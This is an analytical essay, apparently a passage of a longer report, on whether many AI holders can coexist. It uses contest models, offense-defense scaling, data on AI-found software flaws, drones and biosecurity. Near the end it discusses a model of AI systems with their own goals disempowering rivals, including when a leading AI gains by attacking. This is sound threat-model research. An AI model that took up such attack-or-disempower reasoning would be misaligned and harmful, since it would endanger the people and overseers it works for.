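Here n actors compete, Fᵢ is the effort of actor i, and pᵢ is its chance of winning or its share. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly a small edge in effort raises the chance of winning. If one of two rivals makes twice the effort of the other, its odds are 2 to 1 when m is 1, 4 to 1 when m is 2, and about 1.4 to 1 when m is 0.5. When m is extremely large, the slightest edge guarantees victory, as in the model by Niou and colleagues.

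*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) explains that a side's performance depends partly on its arms and partly on chance. Chance matters less when conflict is more decisive, that is, when m is higher. The paper adds that the formula can apply even if nobody fights, because rivals may arm mainly to improve their bargaining position, then settle on terms that reflect who would probably have won.

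Suppose two rivals hold 60 and 40 percent of all resources, put everything into a contest, divide the total by this rule, and then repeat the contest with their winnings. If m is 0.5, the leader falls to 55 percent after one round and keeps falling toward 50. If m is 1, nothing changes. If m is 2, the leader rises to 69 percent, then 83.5, and has more than 99 percent after four rounds. Each round raises the ratio of the leader's share to the rival's to the power m, so a lead shrinks if m is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Even with m at 1.1, the leader rises from 60 percent to 74 after ten rounds and 94 after twenty.

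This is only an illustration, because real rivals don't stake everything they own every time. If only a tenth of their resources is at stake in each round, then with an m of 2 the leader reaches about 72 percent after ten rounds. Secure property therefore slows the shift toward the leader but doesn't change its direction. In the full models, each side also chooses how much to fight.

Decisiveness differs from the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to defend. Even when neither attackers nor defenders have an advantage, a slightly stronger side can win nearly everything.

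### Production, fighting and the number of rivals

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) used this kind of model to ask when rivals can coexist under anarchy, which he defined as a system whose members can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Examples in a reprint of the article (Hirshleifer, Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2009) include struggles between countries over the world's resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals fighting over females. Such a system can last, and it has regular patterns that economists can study.

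Each contestant in the model divides its effort between production and fighting. Production turns the resources it controls into income, while fighting wins it more resources or protects the ones it has. A contestant that only produces will lose its resources to others, and one that only fights will earn nothing. A state with many AI chips faces a similar choice between using them for its economy and using them for cyberattacks, weapons design and defense.

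Hirshleifer found that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns, and if everyone's income stays above a viability minimum, the least a contestant needs to survive.

The first condition matters even when rivals differ only slightly in how aggressive they are. Suppose each side's resources are whatever it won last time, and it devotes a fixed fraction of them to fighting. For m below one, the ratio of the two sides' resources settles at the ratio of those fractions, raised to the power m/(1 − m). If one side devotes 10 percent more of its resources to fighting than its rival, it ends up 1.1 times as large when m is 0.5, about 2.4 times as large when m is 0.9, and about 12,500 times as large when m is 0.99. When m reaches one, any lasting difference in priorities eventually gives one side everything, and when m is above one,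 a head start is enough to produce the same outcome.

More contestants make the second condition harder to meet. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) analyzes a model similar to Hirshleifer's, in which everyone's output goes into a common pool and the actors fight over how to divide it. If n identical actors fight individually, each ends up with 1/(1 + m(n − 1)) of its peacetime income, where m is the decisiveness of conflict. When m is one, two actors each put half of their resources into fighting, five put in 80 percent and ten put in 90 percent.

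Suppose an actor needs a fifth of its peacetime income to survive. The pool can then support nine actors if decisiveness, m, is 0.5, five if m is 1 and only three if m is 2. Each newcomer adds to the pool, but it also fights for a share, and the others respond by fighting harder. If holders of AI could seize one another's output this freely, more holders would make each one poorer until some dropped out.

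When anarchy fails, it can give way to hierarchy, in which somebody rules, or to what Hirshleifer called amorphy, in which nobody holds anything for long. Fish in the open sea live in amorphy because their food moves around too much to be worth guarding. AI holders might end up in a similar state if theft became so easy that nobody could protect their secrets or money. There could be many holders, but none would have a secure enough base to be a pole. Very decisive conflict is more likely to lead to hierarchy, because one side ends up with everything.

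In *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order* (1997), the economist Kevin Dowd objects that Hirshleifer's model covers only one kind of anarchy, because disputes don't always lead to violence when there is no ruler. This criticism is fair, and it matters particularly for AI companies. Two American labs compete for customers and engineers, but neither can send soldiers into the other's data center, and courts protect most of what each owns. The model fits rivalry between states better, although states also trade and keep many of their agreements.

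Groups may also be less united than the model assumes. *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken, 2006) finds that in Hirshleifer's model the mix of production and fighting collapses abruptly once decisiveness passes a threshold above one. But if groups consist of individuals who would rather let others in their group fight, the mix can survive even at high decisiveness. Someone who fights for the group bears the full burden of fighting but gets only a fraction of the gain, so members fight less and the group can't fully exploit its advantage. The balance still becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises, and fewer groups can coexist.

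Infighting can limit conquest by absorbing a group's effort. In one case in Hausken's earlier paper, two groups of ten compete for a prize of fixed size, and the members of each group put 180 times as much effort into fighting one another as into fighting the other group. AI could remove this limit. An army of AI agents that all worked reliably for their owner wouldn't shirk or quarrel over the spoils, so its owner would be much more like the single-minded contestant Hirshleifer had in mind.

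### Why a crowd of equals can come apart

In Hausken's result, identical actors end up poorer but still equal. In the model in Papazyan's *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (2025), equality breaks down when there are too many players. The paper is about human societies, where people gain power through lobbying, campaign money, connections or weapons, and it doesn't discuss AI. But its main result counts against the idea that spreading power among more holders makes it more balanced, so it is worth checking how far the argument applies to AI.

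Papazyan uses a different contest success function, the difference form. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that success in a contest may depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. In this form, a player with power x has a weight of e^(λx), and its chance of winning is its weight divided by the total weight of all players. The parameter λ plays a role similar to m's.

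Suppose two rivals have 11 and 10 units of power, and both then grow a hundredfold. In the ratio form with m equal to one, the leader's chance of winning stays at 52 percent. In the difference form with λ equal to 0.1, it starts at about 52 percent, reaches 73 percent when they have 110 and 100 units, and is nearly certain when they have 1,100 and 1,000. If contests between AI systems work more like the difference form, rapid growth could destroy a balance even while every holder's share stays the same. Measuring a lead in shares, which is usually the better method, would miss this danger.

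In Papazyan's model, players inherit power that decays without upkeep, and each decides how much to add. Costs are convex, so adding power twice as fast costs more than twice as much. The players then compete for a prize, consume whatever they win and pass their power on to the next generation.

Two opposing effects follow from the same formula. If a player's chance of winning is p, a little more power improves that chance at a rate of λp(1 − p). This rate is largest when p is one half, so two evenly matched rivals each have a strong reason to invest. Because rushing takes a lot of resources, neither can pull ahead, and they grow stronger together. Economists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running just to stay in place. When p is 0.01 or 0.99, the gain from more power is about 25 times smaller, so a player that is far behind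 has little reason to try to catch up. This is known as the discouragement effect.

With three players, the result depends on where they start. If all three start close together, they can all become strong. If one starts far ahead, the other two give up and the leader becomes what Papazyan calls a dictator. If two start close together and well ahead of the third, they push each other forward and leave the third behind, which produces an oligarchy.

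Each player has less incentive to maintain its power when there are more equally strong players. Among N such players, each wins with probability 1/N, so the gain from a little more power is λ(N − 1)/N². In one of Papazyan's simulations, λ is 4 and the cost of maintaining a little more power at full strength is 0.3. The gain is 1 for two players, 0.64 for five and 0.36 for ten. It still just exceeds the cost for twelve players. With thirteen, it falls below the cost, and equality at full strength becomes unstable.

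Each of the thirteen would now rather let some of its power lapse. If they all did this at exactly the same rate, they would stay equal. But a slightly stronger player has a slightly stronger reason to keep investing, so small differences grow. A few players keep investing while the others drop out. Papazyan presents this as an explanation for the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", his 1911 claim that any large enough organization comes under the control of a few people.

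Several strong players can coexist after the weak have dropped out. In this example, the same calculation gives a maximum of twelve if nothing caps their power. A world of twelve strong AI powers and a million weak holders would be an oligarchy in Papazyan's terms, but it would also be multipolar. Domination by one player is stable too. With the same numbers and no cap, a dictator's power settles at a level where it wins about 92 percent of contests, however many weak rivals it faces.

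The paper's broad claim that power inevitably concentrates in large societies has another exception. By the paper's own stability conditions, a world where everyone is equally weak can last if even the first bit of power isn't worth acquiring. In the simulation, this holds with four or more players. Many holders of capable AI could in principle stay equal by all remaining nearly unarmed, although a holder that was already strong could upset that arrangement.

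In Papazyan's model, raising decisiveness (λ) from 4 to 8 increases the number of strong equals who can coexist from 12 to 25, whereas in Hirshleifer's model greater decisiveness makes coexistence harder. The models differ in what happens to the winnings. Hirshleifer's contestants use them in the next fight, so a decisive contest makes the strong stronger. Papazyan's players consume them, and decisiveness mainly affects how much they want to invest. Among near-equals, greater decisiveness means that falling slightly behind leads to large losses, so everyone invests enough to keep up. Papazyan warns that when players are already unequal, greater decisiveness speeds up concentration instead.

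### How well the models fit holders of AI

AI companies and states are closer to Hirshleifer's contestants in this respect. A company that wins customers can spend the revenue on more chips, and a state that seizes a chip factory can use the chips it produces. Papazyan notes that if winning a conflict also brings power, unequal outcomes become more likely. High decisiveness is therefore probably more dangerous for holders of AI than the calculation with 12 and 25 players suggests.

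The assumption of a fixed prize is more questionable. In an appendix, Papazyan lets the prize vary with the number of players and finds that equality can survive in a large group if the prize grows fast enough. With the simulation's numbers, a hundred strong equals could coexist if the prize were about 7.6 times its original size. If the prize had grown in proportion to the number of players, starting from two, equality would have survived in a group of any size. People who use open models to write software or treat patients enlarge the economy, but territory and the number of advanced chips factories can produce in a given year are more or less fixed. If the poles mainly compete for these, Papazyan's original fixed-prize version is closer to the truth.

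A growing prize is only partly reassuring. In Hausken's model, newcomers produce more for everyone to fight over, so fighting remains worthwhile and consumes most of the gain unless something protects what people produce. Large groups in this model lose income because everyone keeps fighting, whereas those in Papazyan's model lose their balance because most players give up.

Patience could reverse Papazyan's result. Each player in the main model cares only about a single period. Papazyan reports that if players are patient enough, the only stable outcome is that all of them are strong, because building up power takes only a temporary sacrifice and brings a lasting benefit. Governments and large companies plan more than one period ahead, though perhaps not with the extreme patience this requires. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, however, describe models in which a side that cares about the future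 chooses war over a settlement, because defeating a rival now improves its position for years to come.

Open release most clearly breaks the assumption about costs. In Papazyan's model, a weak player never pays less than a strong one to add power at a given pace. But followers can download a published model for almost nothing, even if its developer spent billions of dollars training it. This weakens the discouragement effect. The assumption still holds for chips and electricity, which a larger rival may get at a better price.

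Hirshleifer's unitary contestants and Papazyan's players cannot form alliances, so both models leave out the most obvious way for weak actors to stop a strong one. Papazyan suggests coalitions as a topic for future work.

The models give no reason to expect that a million extra holders of capable AI will make power more evenly balanced. Plurality is more likely to last among a few closely matched poles with secure resources, as long as the contests between them aren't too decisive.

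The value of m varies between contests over AI. In a market where every customer can switch instantly to the best model, a slightly better product might take most of the sales. If customers have different needs or find switching difficult, a small lead is worth much less. In war, Lanchester's law implies that doubling an army's numbers can quadruple its fighting strength, which points to a high m. Nuclear deterrence points to a low m, because even a tenfold lead in warheads may be worth little.

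Open weights might make some contests more decisive. If one holder has better models and another has more chips, it is hard to predict who will win. Once both run the same model, the result may depend much more reliably on the chips. But when two copies of a strong chess program play each other, most games are draws, even if one gets somewhat more time to think. Some contest models account for draws by including the chance of an impasse, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe as leaving both sides in the same bargaining position as before. If well-matched AI systems usually fight to a draw, a holder with more chips would gain much less from attacking than its hardware advantage suggests.

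## Offense and defense when everyone has the same tools

A holder with more chips than its rivals still has to get through their defenses. If attacking takes several times the resources that defending does, even a large lead may not be enough to eliminate anyone, but a small holder might ruin a large one if attacking takes few resources. Political scientists call this relation between attack and defense the offense-defense balance. An open model gives attackers and defenders the same tool, so its effect on plurality depends partly on which side gets more use out of it.

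### Defining and measuring the balance

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways in which attack can be easier than defense. Money spent on attack may achieve more than money spent on defense, or the side that moves first may gain an advantage. Jervis argued that easy attack worsens the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbors into arming too. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann (1998) treated the advantage of striking first separately. They defined the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

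This ratio is hard to measure. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that it may change with the level of spending. If $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, $6 million may not be just enough to beat $2 million. Success can be a matter of degree, as when a cyberattack shuts down part of a power grid. The balance also depends on what the attacker wants and how it fights, so the same period may favor attack at sea and defense on land. Critics add that many weapons can be used for both attack and defense, and that results on land depend heavily on how well commanders use their forces. Before 1914, the European powers badly misjudged the balance, failing to see how much machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened the defender.

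Scholars also disagree about what happens when attack is easy. It might make the outcome of a war so uncertain that cautious leaders avoid starting one. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention this argument but don't take a side.

### Cheap conquest and cheap destruction

If conquest gets easier, the number of poles tends to fall. Suppose one holder has 40 percent of all power and three others have 20 percent each. If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, the leader can't conquer anyone. If it needs only one and a half to one, the leader can absorb one rival's resources and reach 60 percent. It would then be three times as strong as each remaining rival, and neither could resist it without allying with the other.

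Tools that make destruction easier don't necessarily make conquest easier. The WannaCry attack of 2017 encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment to unlock them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) puts the economic losses at more than $4 billion, of which only about $250,000 reached the attackers' account. Investigators blamed North Korea, which gained almost no power from the damage.

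Tools that make destruction easy threaten plurality indirectly. Suppose a thousand groups could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one in a thousand chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 63 percent. People would then have good reason to support an authority that could watch everyone, and whoever provided this protection might become the single dominant power. Deterrence is a weaker alternative than it is among a few nuclear states, because it requires knowing who attacked and being able to punish them.

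When a new AI capability favors offense, it matters whether the attacker gains the victim's resources or only destroys them. In cyberspace and biology, people mostly fear that AI will be used to destroy. Cheap drones could help with either.

### Why offense may gain first and defense later

Garfinkel and Dafoe studied what happens when an attacker and a defender both invest more but the ratio of their investments stays the same. In two simple models, one of cyberattacks and one of ground invasions, they found that more investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

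The cyber model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix them don't. Suppose a program has N flaws, and attacker and defender search it independently, each finding a share p. The attacker finds Np flaws. The defender has also found a share p of those and fixed them, so the attacker is left with

Np(1 − p)

If there are ten flaws and each side independently has a 10% chance of finding each one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. The average rises to 2.5 when the chance is 50% and falls back to 0.9 when it is 90%. When both sides search very little, the attacker finds few flaws but can use almost all of them, because the defender has rarely found the same ones. When both search thoroughly, the attacker finds nearly every flaw, but the defender has already fixed most of them.

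The model also helps explain an old disagreement about whether looking for flaws in order to fix them does much good. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that it does little, because attackers would seldom have found the same flaws. In the model he is right when p is low, since a defender who finds a tenth of all flaws removes only a tenth of the attacker's. That share rises to nine tenths when the defender finds nine tenths of all flaws.

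It also shows why a single ratio of attacker effort to defender effort can mislead. To expect one usable flaw out of ten, an attacker has to find about 1.1 flaws if the defender has found one, two if the defender has found five, and all ten if the defender has found nine. If each find takes the same effort, the attacker needs slightly more effort than the defender in the first and last cases, but 40 percent as much in the second.

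A low average number of usable flaws can still be dangerous if one is enough to break in. If a program has ten flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p = 0.9, the attacker has at least one usable flaw about 61 percent of the time. Large programs are harder to secure because a defender who finds 99 percent of a thousand flaws still leaves about ten for an equally thorough attacker.

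Having the same tools probably helps the defender. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, but two copies of one AI model working on the same code are likely to find many of the same flaws. If they always found the same ones, the attacker would never have a usable flaw, however hard it searched. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected highly optimized tools to make discoveries more alike and judged that this would favor defense. If the attacker's model has open weights, a developer can run it on new code before releasing the code. The attacker can still get ahead with more computing power or a better model that it keeps private.

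The invasion model works similarly. The defender doesn't know where along a front the attacker will try to break through, so it spreads its forces evenly across the possible points, while the attacker concentrates its own. Only a limited number of troops can usefully fight at one point, and the attacker must outnumber the defender there because defending troops have cover. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, there are ten points, each side can use at most one unit of force at each, and the attacker needs a local advantage of two to one. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it faces a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through, and with four, 0.8 do. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through.

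The Normandy landings of 1944 depended on this kind of gap. The Allies deceived the Germans about where they would land, so German forces had to cover many possible sites. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have defended all the likely sites more easily, but the Allies might have struggled to land the extra troops, since they were already running short of room on at least one beach.

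### Where the pattern breaks down

Defense catches up in these models because the attacker has a limited number of openings, the defender can eventually cover them all, and a covered opening is nearly safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets these conditions. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90 percent of the time. With ten missiles and ten interceptors, one missile gets through on average, and with a thousand of each, a hundred do. The defender can't fill the sky with interceptors because they would get in each other's way, so the attacker's advantage grows without limit as both sides invest more.

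Software may not meet the conditions either, because people keep writing more of it. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws to a system every year, each side takes a year on average to find a given flaw, and the defender fixes each flaw as soon as it finds it. At any moment, the attacker will know of about 50 flaws that the defender hasn't found. If AI lets both sides search ten times as fast, that number falls to 5. But if AI also leads programmers to add flaws ten times as fast, it returns to 50. The defender gains only if AI speeds up the discovery of flaws more than it speeds up their creation.

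Late patching leaves companies exposed even if developers find every flaw the moment it appears, because attackers can study a published fix to learn what the flaw was. If developers fix 100 flaws a year and a company takes two months to install each fix, it will have about 17 publicly known flaws unpatched at any time.

### Software flaws found and fixed

AI has made discovery much faster. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in the academic benchmark CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. In the ten-flaw model, the attacker's usable flaws would fall from 1.6 to about 1.3, and the worst point would already have passed. But CyberGym consists of flaws that people had already discovered, so models may find a much smaller share of the unknown ones in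 real software.

The number of flaws found in real software has also risen. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with AI's help. Attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of the new flaws. In 2025, they exploited 422 of more than 40,000, or about 1 percent, according to VulnCheck figures in CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*.

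Even a small share of a much larger total means more flaws in use. The totals also leave out the flaws that attackers have found and kept secret, whose number matters most in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The figures show that discovery has accelerated, but not whether attackers or defenders are gaining.

Fixes have not kept up with the discovery of software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. In early November, VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in the ledger but only 217 fixes (2026, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming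 Findings*). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

Comparing the 217 flaws fixed with the 37,966 found is too harsh, because most had not yet reached anyone who could fix them. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, had received 4,866 flaws besides the 217 they had fixed. They had therefore fixed about 4 percent of the flaws they received, which is still low. Some reports were also of little use. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34.

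The ledger also contains little information about large companies because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, it covers only open-source projects. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix. These companies employ security engineers who can work through a long list of flaws. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and so far AI has given them more reports to read than help in dealing with them.

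AI could eventually write the fixes as well, but this has been harder than finding the flaws. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password company 1Password, describes a 2026 test in which the three researchers asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The researchers varied the instructions and the amount of help, and both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or changed how the program behaved. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and the models' developers have since released stronger ones, so the result is better evidence that fixing flaws has lagged behind finding them than that it always will.

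Defense depends partly on who gets access first. If large companies can use the best model months before attackers have an open one of similar strength, they can fix their software in time. A small project without early access doesn't get this head start. In October, Anthropic offered free scans to open-source projects that sign up, which narrows the gap in finding vulnerabilities, but the projects still have to check the reports and repair the code.

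### Organizations that patch late

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants a flaw fixed as a single defender. This works for widely shared software, since a clinic benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows even if it has never looked for flaws itself. But the clinic still has to install the fix, and it may also depend on old, custom-built programs that nobody else is checking for flaws.

Murphy and Stone call organizations like this "trailing-edge". They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the attack. In March 2017, the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in software it used. Its staff patched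 their systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May, took records on about 148 million Americans and went unnoticed for 76 days. Two years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automated patching and a proper inventory of Equifax's systems.

Murphy and Stone argue that most careless organizations have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce and choose profitable targets. Suppose breaking into a dental practice takes $2,000 of a skilled person's time and brings in $500. A rational criminal wouldn't bother, but if an AI agent can do it for $50, every practice with a known flaw becomes worth attacking. The agent can also read a newly published fix and work out how to exploit the flaw behind it. One of the two authors did this for several serious flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024.

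In the ten-flaw model, if the share of flaws the attacker finds rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the defender's share stays at 0.1, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises from 0.9 to 8.1. OD-scaling can help defenders only if they keep up with attackers.

Murphy and Stone's argument is partly a forecast. It rests on surveys, economic reasoning and a few well-known cases, and they didn't measure how much AI had increased attacks on small firms. They also accept that defenders should gain in the long run, as AI reviews new code before anyone uses it and keeps track of forgotten servers. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that organizations are not releasing updates more often, even though each update fixes more flaws. The number of updates to install may therefore grow more slowly than the number of flaws.

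Small organizations can also move their data to a large cloud company and let its engineers handle security. This is probably the best defense for most of them, but it makes them depend on a few large holders that can raise prices, inspect data or cut them off. Capable AI could make small holders safer but less independent. That would help preserve the poles, but not the wide spread of power that supporters of open release usually hope for.

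### Drones and air defenses

In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested many observers' assumption that drones would favor attackers because they are cheap and hard to detect. They studied whether armed drones weighing more than 600 kilograms at takeoff could regularly get through an integrated air defense system, which combines many radars, missiles, guns and aircraft. They examined the engineering literature on radar, signal processing and air defense, then compared their conclusions with evidence from recent wars.

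They concluded that current drones could not hide from radar. These drones aren't particularly small. The Turkish TB2 has a wingspan of 12 meters, compared with 9.5 for an F-16 fighter. Flying low hides a drone from radar on the ground, but works much less well against radar on a mast, a mountain or an aircraft. Radars used to ignore slow objects to avoid tracking birds, but modern ones can follow hundreds of targets and separate the drones from the clutter.

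Calcara and colleagues were more cautious about future drones. Stealth would make drones harder to detect, but it is expensive and difficult to build, and it loses value once many countries own the same design and can study it. Large numbers of drones could overwhelm a defense, but defenders can also use automation, jamming and guns that fire clouds of metal fragments. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise think defensive drones might one day fill the air around a target and produce OD-scaling, but they regard this as far from certain.

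In the wars that Calcara and colleagues reviewed, drones did best against weak defenses. In Libya in 2019, one side flew Chinese drones almost freely because the other had only guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Turkey then sent the weaker side radars and two batteries of larger missiles, which soon shot the drones down. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan's drones faced obsolete Armenian defenses that Turkish equipment had jammed. Ukraine's TB2s were useful in the first days of the Russian invasion, but a Ukrainian pilot said they were "almost useless" once Russia had organized its air defenses.

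The study leaves out small drones, which became central to the later fighting in Ukraine, and it examines whether defenses can stop drones but not what that costs. A defender that fires a $1 million missile at every $50,000 drone may hit them all and still run out of money first. Glaser and Kaufmann define the offense-defense balance in terms of cost, so the findings don't show that defense has the advantage in their sense.

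The results are mildly reassuring for plurality among the largest powers, since those with good air defenses seem hard to defeat with large drones. Small states are much more exposed. An open model might help them design and fly drones, but it can't provide a national network of radars and interceptors. Libya's weaker side survived the drones because it relied on a patron, much as a small business relies on a cloud company.

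### Biological attack and defense

AI might help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and it might also help others detect an outbreak and develop a vaccine. The evidence is thinner than for cyberattacks, partly because many of the obvious experiments would be illegal or unethical. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe controlled studies and benchmarks that suggest AI can help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, but they want larger studies to confirm this. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

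Most tests examine one tool at a time, but making a weapon takes many steps and perhaps several AI systems, so the results may overstate or understate the risk. Researchers disagree about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables people with little training. The number of groups able to build such a weapon may grow slowly if AI mainly helps experts, but releasing a capable model could increase that number greatly if it helps novices. Users can also remove many safeguards from an open-weight model.

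It isn't clear that defense against pathogens would eventually catch up with offense, as it does in the models of software and invasion. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine takes months to test, manufacture and deliver, and the disease spreads in the meantime. There are also too many possible pathogens to prepare for one by one. Defenses that work against many pathogens at once come closer to covering every possible attack. Bengio and colleagues mention reducing transmission indoors, developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and improving disease surveillance.

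Small and poor countries would probably get these protections late. During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries vaccinated most of their people while many poor ones were still waiting for doses. An open model could help a poor country's scientists design a vaccine, but the country would also need factories, trials and clinics. Cleaner indoor air and better disease surveillance depend less on secret technology, but they also cost money.

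A pathogen is a poor tool of conquest because it can spread back to the attacker's own population, though a state that had secretly vaccinated its people might be an exception. The greater threat to plurality is the demand for control that cheap biological weapons would create. One of the main safeguards is for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. This works only if nearly all of them take part, since a customer refused by one company can try another. States could agree on common rules and enforce them at home without giving up their independence. If some refused and an attack followed, the strongest powers would have a reason and an excuse to impose the rules by force.

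## Head starts, first strikes and preventive war

Even when defense takes fewer resources than attack, it can come too late. A holder that gains a new capability first may use it before its rivals have built a defense against it. If the rivals expect this, they have a reason to attack while they still can.

### A model of head starts

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built the Lag-Attack-Defense model to work out when a head start leaves only one winner. It describes two AI systems pursuing their own goals, though the same arithmetic applies to two states or companies that use AI. By their definition, an attack permanently disempowers any rival that has not finished a defense. The follower starts its takeoff after the leader, and the delay is called the lag. The leader prepares an attack when its takeoff ends, and the follower prepares a defense when its own ends.

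Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes after

takeoff time + attack time

and the defense is ready after

lag + takeoff time + defense time

Takeoff time appears in both sums, so it cancels. The leader becomes the only winner if

attack time < lag + defense time

Being as quick as the leader isn't enough for the follower, which also has to make up the lag.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each one a bell curve around an average. If the lag averages 60 (say, days), attack 6 and defense 3, the defense is ready 57 days too late on average, and the probability of a single winner is about 1. If the lag averages 15, attack 30 and defense 3, the defense is ready 12 days early on average, and the probability falls to about 0.003.

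That last figure is so low partly because the bell curves are narrow. The lag's standard deviation, a measure of its uncertainty, is only three days. If it were 15 days, the same averages would give a probability of about 22 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also lean toward the first case. They tentatively think that defense will probably take longer than attack, and that the lag alone will probably be longer than the attack time.

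The surprising result that takeoff speed doesn't matter depends on the follower doing nothing about defense until its own takeoff is over. If its engineers need a year to secure its systems by ordinary means, they can finish during a two-year takeoff but not a two-month one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend such early work, which they call a defense head start.

Bostrom gives another reason to think that the shape of takeoff matters. Suppose an AI takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A leader with a six-month head start reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower's AI drives most of its own improvement. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, this gap in ability is irrelevant because a finished defense always works. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff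 would matter if success depended on relative capability, as it does in most models of conflict.

They also relax four of the model's assumptions. The simplest version has only two AIs, each knows which of them is ahead, the leader can't defend and the follower can't attack, and both act automatically. If the leader can instead choose whether to attack, its decision depends on how bad failure would be. If victory is worth 1 to the leader, peace 0.5 and a failed attack −1, it should attack if its chance of success is above 75 percent. If a failed attack is worth −100, the chance has to be above 99.5 percent. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend, since an earlier rival may already be preparing an attack. Extra rivals also discourage attack, because the leader must divide its resources and defeat all of them.

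Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still assume, among other things, that there is only one round of conflict and that the two sides can't bargain. They based much of their model on cybersecurity, and they doubt that it suits a conflict between AI and humanity, which would be more like a conventional war. The same doubt applies to conflict between states. An AI might prepare a devastating cyberattack in six days, but it is much harder to believe that it could permanently disempower China in that time.

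### What wide release does to the lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that more AI projects should shorten the lag, because newcomers fill the gaps between one level of capability and the next. Open release shortens it more directly, because once a developer publishes a model, anyone with the hardware to run it has caught up to it.

But a shorter lag prevents domination only if it is less than the attack time minus the defense time. In the first case above, that difference is three days, so cutting the lag from 60 days to 30 would achieve nothing. In the second case it is 27 days, and the same cut would raise the follower's chance of being ready in time from almost zero to about 25 percent. A lag of some months, like that of today's best open models, could be short enough if a decisive attack takes years to prepare, but not if it takes days.

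The threshold also depends on how long attack and defense take. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example with an attack time of 100, a defense time of 50 and a lag of 51, in which the leader barely wins. If scarce resources make attack and defense each take 50 percent longer, the times become 150 and 75, and the follower is safe with the same lag. If AI instead makes everyone faster at planning attacks and defenses while the lag stays the same, the lag matters more, and open releases would have to follow the frontier more closely to do the same good.

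Releasing a model openly adds rivals that the leader would have to defeat, but if they all run copies of that model, they may share its flaws, and a single attack could work against many of them. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think variety among AIs protects plurality. Release also lets a leader with a better private model measure it against the open one and be fairly sure that everyone who depends on the open one is behind.

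### Whether a gradual takeoff prevents domination

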